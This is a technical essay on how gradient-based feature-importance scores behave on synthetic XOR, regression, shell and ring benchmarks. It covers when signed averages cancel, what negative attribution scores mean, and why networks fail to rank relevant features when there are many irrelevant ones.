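| LASSO | A linear model with a penalty on large coefficients | No | No | No |
| Random forest | Many decision trees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive feature elimination | Repeatedly drops the weakest feature from a support vector machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BAHSIC | Drops the features that contribute least to a measure of statistical dependence | Yes | No | Yes |
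| mRMR | Picks features that are informative about the target but not redundant | No | No | Yes |
| CCM, from the 2017 study | Picks the subset that leaves the least variance in the target unexplained | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the method's top five included every relevant feature in all five runs. LASSO fails on XOR because it is linear, and forward selection and mRMR fail because they begin with single features, none of which is informative alone. The averaged gradient's failure needs a different explanation, because its network receives all ten features at once.

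### Whether the average is signed

Wojtas and Chen attribute the averaged gradient to Hechtlinger's *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (2016), which averages each feature's signed input gradient over the test set. Hechtlinger trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative from their words, and the average gradient was 0.096 for "excellent" and −0.160 for "worst". He used the size of the gradient only in a separate experiment, to rank the words within a single review.

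A signed mean suited this network because the network was almost linear. Each word's gradient had nearly the same value in every review, so little cancelled out in the average. Hechtlinger built a simple classifier that adds up the average gradients of the words in a review and checks whether the total is positive. It agreed with the network on 24,907 of 25,000 test reviews.

Whether Wojtas and Chen averaged signed gradients or absolute values is less certain. They describe the method as an average of "saliency maps", and Sarpong and Commey define saliency both as the signed gradient and as its absolute value. Wojtas and Chen's released code, *FeatureImportanceDL*, contains their own method and a generator for the XOR data, but not the averaged gradient. They write that they strictly followed the original settings of each rival method, which makes the signed mean more likely.

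If Wojtas and Chen used a signed mean, they still had to decide how to sort it. Hechtlinger lists the strongest positive and the strongest negative words separately, so he evidently counts −0.160 as a strong influence, but in Wojtas and Chen's own method a negative score marks a feature as unimportant. They may have sorted the signed mean by value, sorted it by magnitude, or used the mean absolute value, and these choices lead to different predictions for the three datasets.

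The XOR network has four outputs, so there is also a choice of which one to differentiate, and the paper does not specify it. Summing the four class probabilities first would give a gradient of zero everywhere, since they always add up to 1.

### Why signed gradients cancel on four-class XOR

The XOR data start from the eight corners of a cube, (v₀, v₁, v₂), where each coordinate is −1 or 1. Two corners belong to the same class if they have the same values of v₀v₂ and v₁v₂. Reversing all three signs leaves both products unchanged, so each class is a pair of opposite corners.

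| v₀v₂ | v₁v₂ | Corners in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) |

The generator creates an example by taking one of the class's two corners and adding normal noise with variance σ² to each coordinate. It then adds seven irrelevant features drawn from a standard normal distribution, for a total of ten features. Without the noise, one relevant feature would give no information about the class, two would narrow the four classes to two, and all three would determine the class.

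For a class with corners v and −v, the probability density of the relevant features x = (x₀, x₁, x₂) is proportional to:

exp(−|x − v|² / 2σ²) + exp(−|x + v|² / 2σ²)

Since |v|² = 3 for every corner, expanding the squares turns this into:

exp(−(|x|² + 3) / 2σ²) × 2 cosh(v·x / σ²)

Here v·x is v₀x₀ + v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, and cosh(t) is the average of eᵗ and e⁻ᵗ, which is the same for t and −t. The first factor is identical for all four classes, so it has no effect on which class is most likely. Dropping it and taking the logarithm gives an ideal score for the class:

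score(x) = log(2 cosh(v·x / σ²))

Its gradient with respect to each relevant feature is:

∂score/∂xᵢ = (vᵢ / σ²) × tanh(v·x / σ²)

The function tanh ranges from −1 to 1 and changes sign when its argument does, so replacing x with −x reverses the sign of the gradient. For example, with σ² = 0.5 and the class in the first row of the table, the gradient for each relevant feature is about 2 at (1, 1, 1) and about −2 at (−1, −1, −1).

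The data distribution gives x and −x equal probability, so the gradients cancel in pairs and the signed mean is exactly zero. The irrelevant features also have a signed mean of zero because the score does not depend on them. All ten features therefore tie, even when sorted by size. The same argument applies to an ideal network's class probabilities, which also stay the same when x becomes −x.

The mean absolute gradient, by contrast, is about 1.75 for each relevant feature when σ² = 0.5 and still zero for the rest, so it would rank the features perfectly.

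The cancellation is not quite complete in a finite sample. Over 1,024 test examples, the signed means of the relevant features would typically differ from zero by about 0.06, so an irrelevant feature with a constant spurious slope of 0.1 would usually rank above all three.

A signed mean of input × gradient would have avoided the problem. When x becomes −x, both the feature's value and its gradient change sign, so their product stays the same. On the ideal score, the signed mean is about 1.1 for each relevant feature. The products cancelled in the two-feature formula −ab because a single output represented both labels. Here each class has its own score, which is lowest where v·x = 0 and rises in both directions.

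The amount of noise in the XOR data is also uncertain. Wojtas and Chen give the variance as 0.5, but their generator, *DataGenerator.py*, uses a variance of 1. The best possible classifier uses only the signs of the three relevant features and is correct when the noise has flipped none or all of them. Its accuracy is 78% at a variance of 0.5 and 60% at a variance of 1, compared with 25% for guessing. The symmetry holds in both cases, but the noisier version is much harder for a network to learn.

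The example script in the repository also creates the training, validation and test data from the same random seed, so 64 of the 1,024 test examples are exact copies of training examples. The published experiments may have used different seeds.

### Four slopes in the regression formula

The regression target is:

Y = −2 sin(2X₀) + max(X₁, 0) + X₂ + exp(−X₃) + noise

The features and the noise are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula is a sum of separate terms, so each feature's importance can be calculated exactly. For example, the derivative of the sine term is −4 cos(2X₀). The mean of cos(2X₀) is e⁻², or about 0.135, so the signed mean of the gradient is about −0.54.

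| Feature | Term | Signed mean of gradient | Mean absolute gradient | Variance contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | −2 sin(2X₀) | −0.54 | 2.55 | 2.00 |
| X₁ | max(X₁, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| X₂ | X₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₃ | exp(−X₃) | −1.65 | 1.65 | 4.67 |
| X₄ to X₉ | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting the signed means from highest to lowest puts X₂ and X₁ first, then the six irrelevant features, then X₀ and X₃. The top five would include three irrelevant features and leave out X₀ and X₃, which contribute most of the variance. The relevant features would have a median rank of 5.5, no better than random.

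The two negative scores have different causes. The exponential term always falls as X₃ rises, so the negative sign is correct for every example. The sine term rises and falls with X₀, and its slope is positive in about 41% of examples. The positive and negative slopes mostly cancel, leaving a signed mean of −0.54, which is a poor guide to how the output responds to X₀ in any particular example.

For standard normal features, integration by parts shows that the mean of the derivative f′(X) equals the mean of X × f(X), a result known as Stein's lemma. The mean of X × f(X) is also the slope of the best straight line through f. So on this problem, the signed mean gradient of a perfectly trained network equals the coefficient that ordinary linear regression would estimate, and it discards everything nonlinear that the network has learned.

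With either kind of average, sorting by size puts the four relevant features first, but their order depends on the measure. The mean absolute gradient ranks X₀ first because its term is steep, although the term only ranges from −2 to 2. Variance ranks X₃ first because the exponential term covers a wider range, from about 0.1 at X₃ = 2 to 7.4 at X₃ = −2. Both orders are valid, so the only clear ground truth is which four features are relevant. Wojtas and Chen support their method's ordering by noting that it matches the random forest's, but a random forest's scores usually reflect how much a feature improves prediction, which is closer to variance than to steepness.

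### The shell data

In the third dataset, examples with label −1 have ten standard normal features. For examples with label +1, the squares of the first four features must also add up to between 9 and 16, which places those four features in a shell between 3 and 4 units from the origin. This shell contains 5.8% of the −1 examples, so if the two labels are equally common, a classifier that predicts +1 inside the shell and −1 elsewhere is right 97% of the time.

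The exact probability of label +1 is about 0.945 inside the shell and zero outside. It is constant except at the boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A trained network replaces each jump with a steep but smooth slope, and gradient methods depend on that slope. At the inner boundary, the output rises with distance from the origin, so the gradient for a relevant feature has the same sign as the feature. In a symmetric network, the signed mean gradient is zero for every feature, as on XOR.

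Yet the averaged gradient found all four relevant features in every run. This would be surprising if Wojtas and Chen had ranked features by signed mean. Cancellation would leave each relevant feature with a small mean of unpredictable sign, and those with negative means would usually rank below the irrelevant features. Ranking by the absolute value of the signed mean could succeed with some luck, because features with large gradients tend to have larger means after cancellation. Averaging absolute gradients should succeed on any reasonably well-trained network. The shell result therefore makes cancellation a less convincing explanation for the failure on XOR, where the symmetry is the same.

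### Cancellation, poor fit or too few examples

On the regression problem, cancellation explains the failure only if Wojtas and Chen sorted the features by signed value. The gradient of the sine term varies widely, but its signed mean is −0.54, with an error of only about 0.14 when averaged over 410 examples. Sorting by the absolute value of the mean would therefore find all four features on a well-trained network.

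LASSO's result gives some support to the idea that Wojtas and Chen sorted by value. In four of the five regression runs, its penalty was 0.001 or less, so it was almost the same as ordinary linear regression. Its coefficients should then have been close to the signed means in the table, with errors of about 0.1. Sorting them by size would nearly always put all four relevant features in the top five, but LASSO did not find them in every run. Sorting by value would make it miss X₀ and X₃. The shell result instead suggests sorting by size, so they may have treated the two methods differently.

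If they did sort by size, the most likely cause is a poorly fitted network. Assuming ten inputs, the XOR network has about 3,200 parameters and the regression network about 7,450, and each was trained on about 410 noisy examples. Such networks can easily have substantial slopes for irrelevant features, which affect both kinds of average.

Two other methods succeeded with nearly the same networks as the averaged gradient. Deep feature selection succeeded on XOR with the same hidden layers, plus a penalty that shrinks the weights on individual inputs. Forward selection succeeded on regression with the same architecture and training procedure, but it trained on small sets of features. The averaged gradient used neither the penalty nor small feature sets. So this kind of network could detect the relevant features in both problems when something limited the influence of the irrelevant ones.

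Wojtas and Chen's own method had the highest accuracy on XOR and the lowest error on regression, but its network also had different training conditions and inputs. It was trained on many versions of each example with different features removed, which they compare to a standard technique against overfitting. It also had twenty inputs instead of ten, with the second ten indicating which features were present. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* (2020), one reviewer asked whether the rival methods also had the doubled input. According to the supplement, the averaged-gradient network did not. Because both the network and the importance score differed, the comparison cannot show which was responsible for the better results.

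A network's gradients can mislead even when the network is accurate. Wojtas and Chen also trained networks to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s. The network used for the averaged gradient was right 99.27% of the time, compared with 99.31% for their own method, but they judged the gradient's importance map to be uninterpretable. These images have no known answer, so that judgement is only a visual impression. It is plausible, though, because pixels at the edge are blank in almost every image. Training therefore barely changes the weights attached to them, and their gradients can still reflect the random values those weights started with.

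The number of examples matters mainly through its effect on the network. The data contained enough information, since the random forest and CCM found every relevant feature on all three problems. In the 2017 study, CCM needed fewer than 50 examples for the XOR and shell data, although Chen and colleagues gave it the number of features to find. The exponential term may be an exception. Half of its mean square comes from the 2.3% of examples in which X₃ is below −2, or about nine in a training set of 410. A network that fits those examples badly will underestimate how steep the term is.

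### Squaring the gradients before averaging

Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, ran a similar regression test without cancellation and with far more data. Their score squares each gradient, averages the squares over the training examples and takes the square root. They chose squares specifically to stop positive and negative values from cancelling. Their target was:

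Y = cos(X₁) + sin(X₂) + 2X₃ + X₄ + X₅/100 + noise

The features are again independent standard normal variables, and the noise has a variance of 0.01. A network trained on 8,500 examples had a mean squared error of 0.0127 on new data, close to the minimum of 0.01 that the noise allows. X₃ scored twice as high as X₄, the cosine and sine terms scored about the same, and X₅ scored almost zero.

These results agree with the formula. Scaled to add up to 100, the exact scores are 45 for X₃, 23 for X₄, 17 for X₂, 15 for X₁ and 0.2 for X₅. A signed mean would have given X₁ a score of zero, because the slope of a cosine is positive as often as it is negative. X₁ would then have ranked below X₅, which Horel and colleagues included as a negligible feature.

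*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) recommends squared gradients for a related reason. Some methods explain a prediction by averaging gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the input. The paper shows that the sign of the resulting score can depend on the size of the perturbation, so a negative score does not necessarily mean a negative contribution. Signed scores from different perturbation sizes can also cancel when added together.

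Horel and colleagues' score, which squares the gradients, is almost the same for X₀ (2.83) and X₃ (2.72) when applied to the exact formula in Wojtas and Chen's regression problem. The mean absolute gradient puts X₀ well ahead. Squaring gives more weight to the few examples in which the exponential term is very steep. It also discards the sign of X₃'s score, which was correct for every example.

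## Negative scores from a network that learns which features to keep

Wojtas and Chen's own method found every relevant feature on all three synthetic problems. It also ranks features by a gradient, in this case a mask gradient, which is the derivative of a predicted loss with respect to a switch that includes or excludes a feature. Wojtas and Chen report negative scores for the irrelevant features and interpret them as "unimportant". A negative score could also mean that a feature harms prediction, or only that other features are more useful. The correct interpretation depends on how the method produces the score.

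### How the two networks work

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each feature. A one keeps the feature and a zero blanks it out. On the synthetic data, every mask keeps exactly five of the ten features. One network, the operator, predicts the target from the kept features. The other network, the selector, receives only the mask and predicts the operator's average loss, which is the prediction error that training tries to reduce. Training has five steps:

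1. Wojtas and Chen train the operator on random masks for 6,000 batches, with 32 masks in each batch.
2. They record the operator's loss for each mask and train the selector to predict it.
3. They use the selector to search for a better mask. The search starts with every entry at ½, computes the selector's gradient and keeps the five most promising features. It then tries swapping kept features for excluded ones and accepts a swap if the predicted loss falls.
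4. They train the operator on a new batch of masks. Half are random, and the rest are the mask from step 3, the best mask from the previous round and slightly altered copies. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the loss on separate validation data stops improving.
5. They run the search once more and use the selector's gradient at the final mask as the importance scores.

With ten features there are only 252 masks of this size, so a program could try them all. The selector is more useful on larger problems. In an experiment on DNA data, Wojtas and Chen kept 35 of 102 features, for which there are more than 10²⁷ possible masks.

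Mask gradients avoid the cancellation that affects averaged input gradients on XOR, because the loss is averaged over examples before it is differentiated. Without noise, the lowest possible loss on four-class XOR is 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) with one relevant feature or none, 0.69 with two and zero with all three. Removing any one of the three from a complete set therefore raises the loss by 0.69. Starting the search at ½ also helps, because adding a single feature to an empty mask would not change the loss. If we extend the loss to fractional masks with the simplest formula that fits these values, its slope at ½ is −0.52 for each relevant feature.

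### What a useless feature should score

The nonlinear regression problem shows what the selector should learn. Because its terms are independent, leaving out a feature raises the mean squared error of the best possible operator by the variance of that feature's term. Including the noise variance of 1, the ideal selector is therefore:

loss(m) = 9.01 − 2.00m₀ − 0.34m₁ − 1.00m₂ − 4.67m₃

Here mᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps Xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The sign of the gradient is reversed so that a higher score means a more useful feature. In theory, the four relevant features then score 2.00, 0.34, 1.00 and 4.67, and the six useless ones score zero.

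With limited data, a useless feature slightly worsens a network's predictions because the network fits some of the feature's random variation. For comparison, in ordinary linear regression with 410 examples and four relevant features, adding an irrelevant one raises the expected error on new examples by about 0.25% of the noise variance. A neural network can fit noise more freely, so the harm may be larger.

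However, this harm appears on new examples, and Wojtas and Chen train the selector on the operator's losses on training examples. Fitting noise in the training examples makes an irrelevant feature look slightly helpful. In the linear regression, it lowers the training error by about 0.24% of the noise variance. Overfitting alone would thus give irrelevant features slightly positive scores. Random starting weights that training has not yet removed could lower the scores.

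### Why five-feature masks leave the sign undetermined

Because every mask keeps five features, the final mask always includes at least one irrelevant feature. The method cannot return a smaller set when three or four features are enough, so only the scores can show which of the five are unnecessary.

The fixed mask size also makes irrelevant features look harmful. On the regression problem, masks that contain a given irrelevant feature have an average loss 0.89 higher than masks that don't. The feature itself does no harm, but it takes a place that a relevant feature could have filled.

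More importantly, the training data do not determine where zero lies on the scale of scores. The entries of every mask add up to 5, so c × (m₀ + … + m₉ − 5) is zero for every mask and any c. Adding this expression to the ideal selector leaves the predicted losses unchanged but lowers every feature's score by c. With c = 1, the relevant features score 1.00, −0.66, 0.00 and 3.67, and the irrelevant ones score −1.00. The new selector is as accurate as the original, but it gives the relevant feature X₁ a negative score.

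Ordinary training can produce such a shift. A linear selector that starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent reaches c = 1.52. The irrelevant features score −1.52, and two relevant features, X₁ and X₂, score −1.18 and −0.52. Wojtas and Chen's selector has three hidden layers, so its shift is unknown, but the linear case shows that irrelevant features can get clearly negative scores even when they do no harm.

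The shift is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking or the method's success in putting relevant features first. However, a score below zero is not by itself evidence that a feature is unimportant. Training the selector on masks of different sizes would remove this ambiguity, because the mask entries would no longer always add up to the same number.

### A reversed sign in the paper

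The description of the method also contains a sign problem. The equation for training the selector uses the operator's loss as the target, so a useful feature should have a negative gradient. Yet Wojtas and Chen write that features with larger gradients contribute more to performance, and their search keeps the features with the largest gradients. The rule for accepting a swap, by contrast, correctly treats a lower selector output as better. They left the equation and the wording unchanged in the published conference version.

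Following the printed instructions could produce the opposite of the intended result. On the ideal regression selector, the irrelevant features have the largest gradients, which are zero, so the search would begin with five irrelevant features. It would then try only one swap, bringing in the sixth irrelevant feature. That swap does not lower the loss, so the search would stop with all four relevant features excluded.

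The released code, *FeatureImportanceDL*, resolves the conflict. It reverses the sign of the gradient before choosing features, with the comment "change sign", and again when it reports the final scores, so a positive score means that including the feature lowers the predicted loss. If Wojtas and Chen used this code for their published results, the error is only in the paper's description.

### What a negative score means for each kind of gradient

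Some researchers differentiate the loss with respect to the features instead of a mask. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label, so a negative gradient means that raising the feature slightly would make the true label more likely.

Suppose a network computes the log-odds of label 1 as 3a − 2b. At a = 1, b = 2, the log-odds are −1 and the probability of label 1 is 27%. If the true label is 1, the loss gradients are −2.19 for a and 1.46 for b. If the true label is 0, they are 0.81 and −0.54. Changing only the true label reverses the sign of both gradients.

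| Score | What a negative value means |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Raising the feature slightly would lower the output. |
| Contribution, such as Integrated Gradients | The method attributes a decrease in the output to the feature's change from its baseline. |
| Loss gradient | Raising the feature slightly would lower the loss, so the true label would become more likely. |
| Mask gradient of predicted loss | Including the feature would lower the predicted loss, so the feature looks useful. |
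| Mask gradient with the sign reversed, as in the released code | Including the feature would raise the predicted loss. With masks of a fixed size, this may be only an effect of the undetermined zero. |

### What the sign of a contribution cannot reveal

The first two rows of the table are not equivalent, because a negative contribution does not reliably mean that raising the feature would lower the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference can be no better than guessing for methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

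The earlier example x(3 − x) shows why. Its output is falling at x = 2, yet any complete method with a zero baseline gives x a score of +2 there. For f(x) = x, the score at x = 2 is also +2, but the output is rising, so the score alone can't tell us whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

The theorem generalises this example. For any behaviour of the output near an input and any score, some function has both, provided the baseline lies outside the region of interest and the class of possible functions is rich enough. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough. A user who sees only a feature's score therefore cannot reliably tell whether the function rises, falls or stays flat as that feature increases near the input. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the scores mislead on every network.

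Bilodeau and colleagues also show that errors can be common among very simple functions. They consider f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the contribution and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of cases. With n = 2 and a baseline that is an equal mix of −0.87 and 0.87, the contribution is positive only if a is above 4. The slope is positive whenever a is above ½, so the signs disagree in about 31% of cases.

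The plain gradient does better on very local questions. For a small enough change in a feature, it can always distinguish a function that responds noticeably from one that barely responds, while complete and linear methods may do no better than guessing. In experiments on eight real datasets, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again to measure the effect directly.

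### Whether to keep the sign when ranking features

Researchers have also tested whether signed scores or absolute values give better rankings. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) used networks that recognise handwritten digits and networks that detect singing in audio. They ranked inputs by loss gradient, most negative first, then replaced either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked inputs with the dataset's average value and measured accuracy.

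Removing the lowest-ranked inputs sometimes improved the predictions. A network that recognises ten digits was 99.03% accurate on complete images. Removing the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels raised its accuracy to 99.6%, while ranking by absolute value gave 99.0% and random removal gave 98.4%. Ranking pixels by the loss gradient multiplied by the input did even better at higher levels of removal. With 70% of the pixels gone, accuracy was still 99.3%, compared with 42.7% for random removal.

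These results show that the sign carries information, but some of it comes from the correct label. Computing a loss gradient requires the true label, so removing pixels with unfavourable gradients moves the image towards that label, and removing the highest-ranked pixels moves it away. On a task with only the digits 0 and 1, removing the top 90% of pixels by signed gradient pushed many images towards the wrong digit and reduced accuracy to 34.8%, which is worse than guessing. Removing the top 90% by absolute value mostly removed information and left accuracy at 53.7%.

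The replacement value also matters. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced pixels with the brightest value in the image instead of the average, the results for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels were reversed. A first-order estimate explains this:

change in loss ≈ (replacement value − original value) × loss gradient

The sign of the gradient alone can't predict the effect of removing a pixel, because removal can mean darkening a bright pixel or brightening a dark one. When the loss gradient is negative, darkening raises the loss and brightening lowers it. This may also explain why multiplying the gradient by the input helped. If the pixel values are standardised so that their average is zero, the negative of this product estimates how much the loss changes when a pixel is replaced with the average.

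Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, found that the better choice depends on how the network was trained. They masked pixels in order of importance, from most to least and then from least to most, and measured the area between the two resulting class-score curves. A larger area means that the ranking separates helpful pixels from unhelpful ones more clearly. They tested both ordinary networks and networks whose training included randomly masked images, which was meant to keep missing pixels from disrupting their predictions.

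On photographs of food, Integrated Gradients gave these areas:

- **Ordinary training:** 11.6 with signs and 22.6 with absolute values.
- **Training with masked images:** 67.7 with signs and 29.4 with absolute values.

The pattern was similar on a dataset of small everyday images. In the networks trained with masking, removing pixels with negative scores raised the class score, as expected if those pixels were evidence against the class. Brocki and Chung conclude that the rapid changes of sign between neighbouring pixels, which other researchers had often treated as errors, may reflect how the network works.

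However, signed scores have an advantage on this measure. A ranking does better when the pixels that lower the class score are at the bottom, but ranking by absolute value puts the pixels that lower it most near the top. Absolute values are suited to finding which pixels the network uses at all. The comparison also involves different networks, so the larger areas may partly reflect changes in what the networks learned.

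*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) shows how mixing up these two questions can spoil a test. In a remove-and-retrain test, researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels from every image, train a new network on what remains and measure how far accuracy falls. With 90% of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient and Integrated Gradients all appeared worse than random removal. Pixels with large negative scores had survived the deletion, and many of them lay on the object, so the new network could still learn from them. When Cai and colleagues deleted pixels by absolute value instead, accuracy in one example fell to 6% below the level for random removal.

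They also prove that a feature can support a class and still get a negative score for it. Suppose two classes both start with a raw score of 0, so each has a probability of 50%. A feature then adds 1 to the first class's raw score and 2 to the second's. The first class's probability falls to 27%, so the feature's contribution is correctly positive for that class's raw score and negative for its probability.

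*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) also compares keeping negative scores, setting them to zero and taking absolute values, using data generated by logic gates, where the relevant inputs are known. It lists absolute values as the setting for Integrated Gradients, which fits a ground truth that records which inputs matter but not the direction of their effect.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) examines methods that follow a path from the baseline to the example and divide each change in output among the features. The most faithful and stable of these methods divided each change according to the size of the gradients and ignored their signs, so a feature's score was negative only if it received more of the decreases in output than of the increases. Restoring the signs in one of these methods made it worse.

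The function 3a − 2b shows the drawback of this approach. As the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the output falls steadily from 0 to −1, so there are only decreases to divide between the features. Both features get negative scores, even though the increase in a raised the output by 3.

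## Ring and XOR problems with up to two thousand irrelevant features

Most of the synthetic problems so far had about ten features. A genetics dataset can have thousands of features and only a few hundred examples, which makes it much easier for a network to fit noise. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) tested importance scores in this situation by mixing a few relevant features with up to 2,046 irrelevant ones. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the revised version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024).

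They obtained global scores by averaging absolute values, so positive and negative scores could not cancel. The errors they found must have another cause.

### The datasets and the grade

Each dataset has 1,000 examples, half of them positive. In the first four datasets, every feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and these rules decide which examples are positive:

- Ring: the point (X₀, X₁) lies within 0.115 of a circle of radius 0.35 around the centre of the square.
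- XOR: exactly one of X₀ and X₁ is above ½.
- Ring and XOR: the example satisfies a narrower ring rule on two features or a stricter XOR rule on two others.
- Ring, XOR and sum: the example satisfies one of those two rules, made stricter again, or two further features plus some noise add up to at least 1.41.

The fifth dataset comes from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The target has seven causes, and another 74 features correlate with it only indirectly.

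For the first four datasets, Passemiers and colleagues started with only the relevant features and added irrelevant ones until there were 2,048 features. Ring and XOR each have eleven versions, with the number of features doubling from 2 to 2,048. The standard network has two hidden layers of 16 units. In each of six runs, the researchers set aside a sixth of the examples for computing importance scores and a fifth of the rest for deciding when to stop training, which left about 667 for adjusting the weights.

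The grade is the share of relevant features among the p top-ranked features, where p is the number of relevant features. This share is averaged over all runs and sizes. With two features in total, every ranking scores 100%. A random ranking scores 50% on average with four features, 25% with eight, and about 18% over all eleven sizes.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
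| Random ranking (calculated) | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Saliency | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 | 53.9 |
| Input × gradient | 34.1 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 54.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 30.3 | 56.8 | 34.2 | 53.6 |
| Feature ablation | 29.5 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 53.3 |
| Shapley value sampling | 33.3 | 55.3 | 32.9 | 52.8 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Relief | 40.2 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
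| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |

The first five methods after the random ranking score features using the same kind of trained network. LassoNet is a network with a penalty that removes features during training. Relief, which uses no network, compares each example with its nearest neighbours in both classes and raises a feature's score if the feature differs more between the classes than within them.

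These averages mostly reflect the number of features at which a method stops finding the relevant ones. On XOR, most methods got much worse from 128 features onwards. A method that found both relevant features at every size up to 64, and neither after that, would average 54.5%, close to the 57.6% for saliency. LassoNet found both at every size up to 512, which is nine of the eleven sizes. Those nine account for its whole average of 81.8%, so it must have found neither feature at 1,024 or 2,048.

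### Why trees and filters find the ring but struggle with XOR

A decision tree splits the examples on one feature at a time. The standard algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the split that best separates the classes at that step, without checking what later splits could achieve.

In the ring data, either ring feature is informative on its own. About 46% of examples are positive when X₀ is ½. The share rises to 80% when X₀ is 0.235 away from ½, and falls to zero near the edges of the square, which the ring does not reach. A split at X₀ = 0.1 leaves 21% positives below it and 54% above. A random forest averages many trees built from such splits (500 here), and it ranked the two ring features above all others even among 2,048 features. The filter mRMR, which starts by measuring how informative each feature is alone, did the same.

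In the XOR data, neither input is informative alone, so every split on X₀ leaves half positives on both sides. The first split therefore depends on chance differences in the sample. If a tree splits X₀ near ½, then X₁ separates the classes perfectly at the next step, but this becomes rarer as more irrelevant features are available for the first split. A tree needs only three splits to represent the rule, so Passemiers and colleagues attribute the forests' score of 54.5% to the greedy algorithm. The score of 11.4% for mRMR is below the random average, probably by bad luck, since missing one relevant feature at a single size lowers the score by 4.5 points.

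It is therefore surprising that forests and mRMR did so well on the combined datasets, which also contain XOR features. If mRMR had always found the two ring features and ranked the rest at random, it would have averaged about 58% on the ring and XOR data. It scored 81.7%, so it must have found many of the XOR features too.

The stricter XOR rule explains this. In the plain XOR data, an example is positive if the product (X₀ − ½)(½ − X₁) is at least zero. The combined dataset applies the same formula to X₂ and X₃ but requires the product to be at least 0.0337. When X₂ is within 0.067 of ½, the product cannot be that large, whatever the value of X₃. Only 31% of examples are positive when X₂ is near ½, compared with 61% when it is near 0 or 1. Each XOR feature is therefore informative on its own, which makes the combined data a much easier test for forests and filters than plain XOR.

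### Why different scores failed together

Passemiers and colleagues applied ten importance scores to the standard network and got almost the same results with each. The results ranged from 55.3% to 57.6% on XOR and from 29.5% to 34.1% on the ring. Saliency and Integrated Gradients differed by 0.8 points on XOR, which amounts to one relevant feature in one run at one size.

Feature ablation and Shapley value sampling don't use gradients. Feature ablation sets a feature to a fixed value and records how much the output changes, while Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values, as SHAP does. If the main problem were that gradients vanish in flat regions or describe only a small neighbourhood, these two methods should have done clearly better than the gradient-based ones. SHAP did beat saliency on the noisy XOR data of Chen and colleagues, but they graded the ranking for each example separately,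 and averaging over many examples removes much of that difference.

A more likely cause is that the networks had not learned the rule. The benchmark measures prediction by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher output than a random negative one, so 50% is chance. With more than 32 features, every model except the random forest scored close to 50% on the ring problem. If a network predicts at chance, even a perfect description of it need not rank the relevant features first.

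The data contained enough information to find the relevant features, at least for XOR. A program could test the XOR rule on each of the roughly 2.1 million pairs that 2,048 features form. The correct pair would match all 1,000 labels, while the best wrong pair would match about 58% of them by chance. A network has to find the correct pair by gradually adjusting its weights, which is much harder.

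To see how easily the networks fit noise, Passemiers and colleagues trained them without early stopping on data in which every feature was irrelevant. With only 64 features, the standard network could fit all 1,000 labels. It has 16 weights for each feature and 305 other parameters, so at 64 features its parameters outnumber the examples. LassoNet did not fit the labels even with 2,048 features, probably because it uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise features. But this barely helped on the ring problem, where LassoNet scored 34.8%.

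Tuning the networks did not solve the problem either. For large numbers of features, the researchers tuned the depth, width, learning rate, regularisation and other settings for up to 12 hours per dataset, but the AUROC was still only 57.0% on the ring and 57.6% on XOR. Some of the original XOR runs may have stopped too soon, because training ended after five rounds without improvement on the held-out examples, and networks often make little progress on XOR before they find the interaction.

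*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that a two-layer network can learn XOR among d features from about d examples multiplied by some power of log d. The benchmark has 1,000 examples, which is fewer than d when there are 1,024 features. With 128 features, one factor of log d gives about 620 examples and two give about 3,000, so the proof doesn't settle whether 1,000 should be enough. The 2026 paper proves that the number of examples in the earlier proof is insufficient when another feature is linearly correlated with the label. Real datasets usually contain such features, so an interaction like XOR may be harder to learn there than in the plain XOR test.

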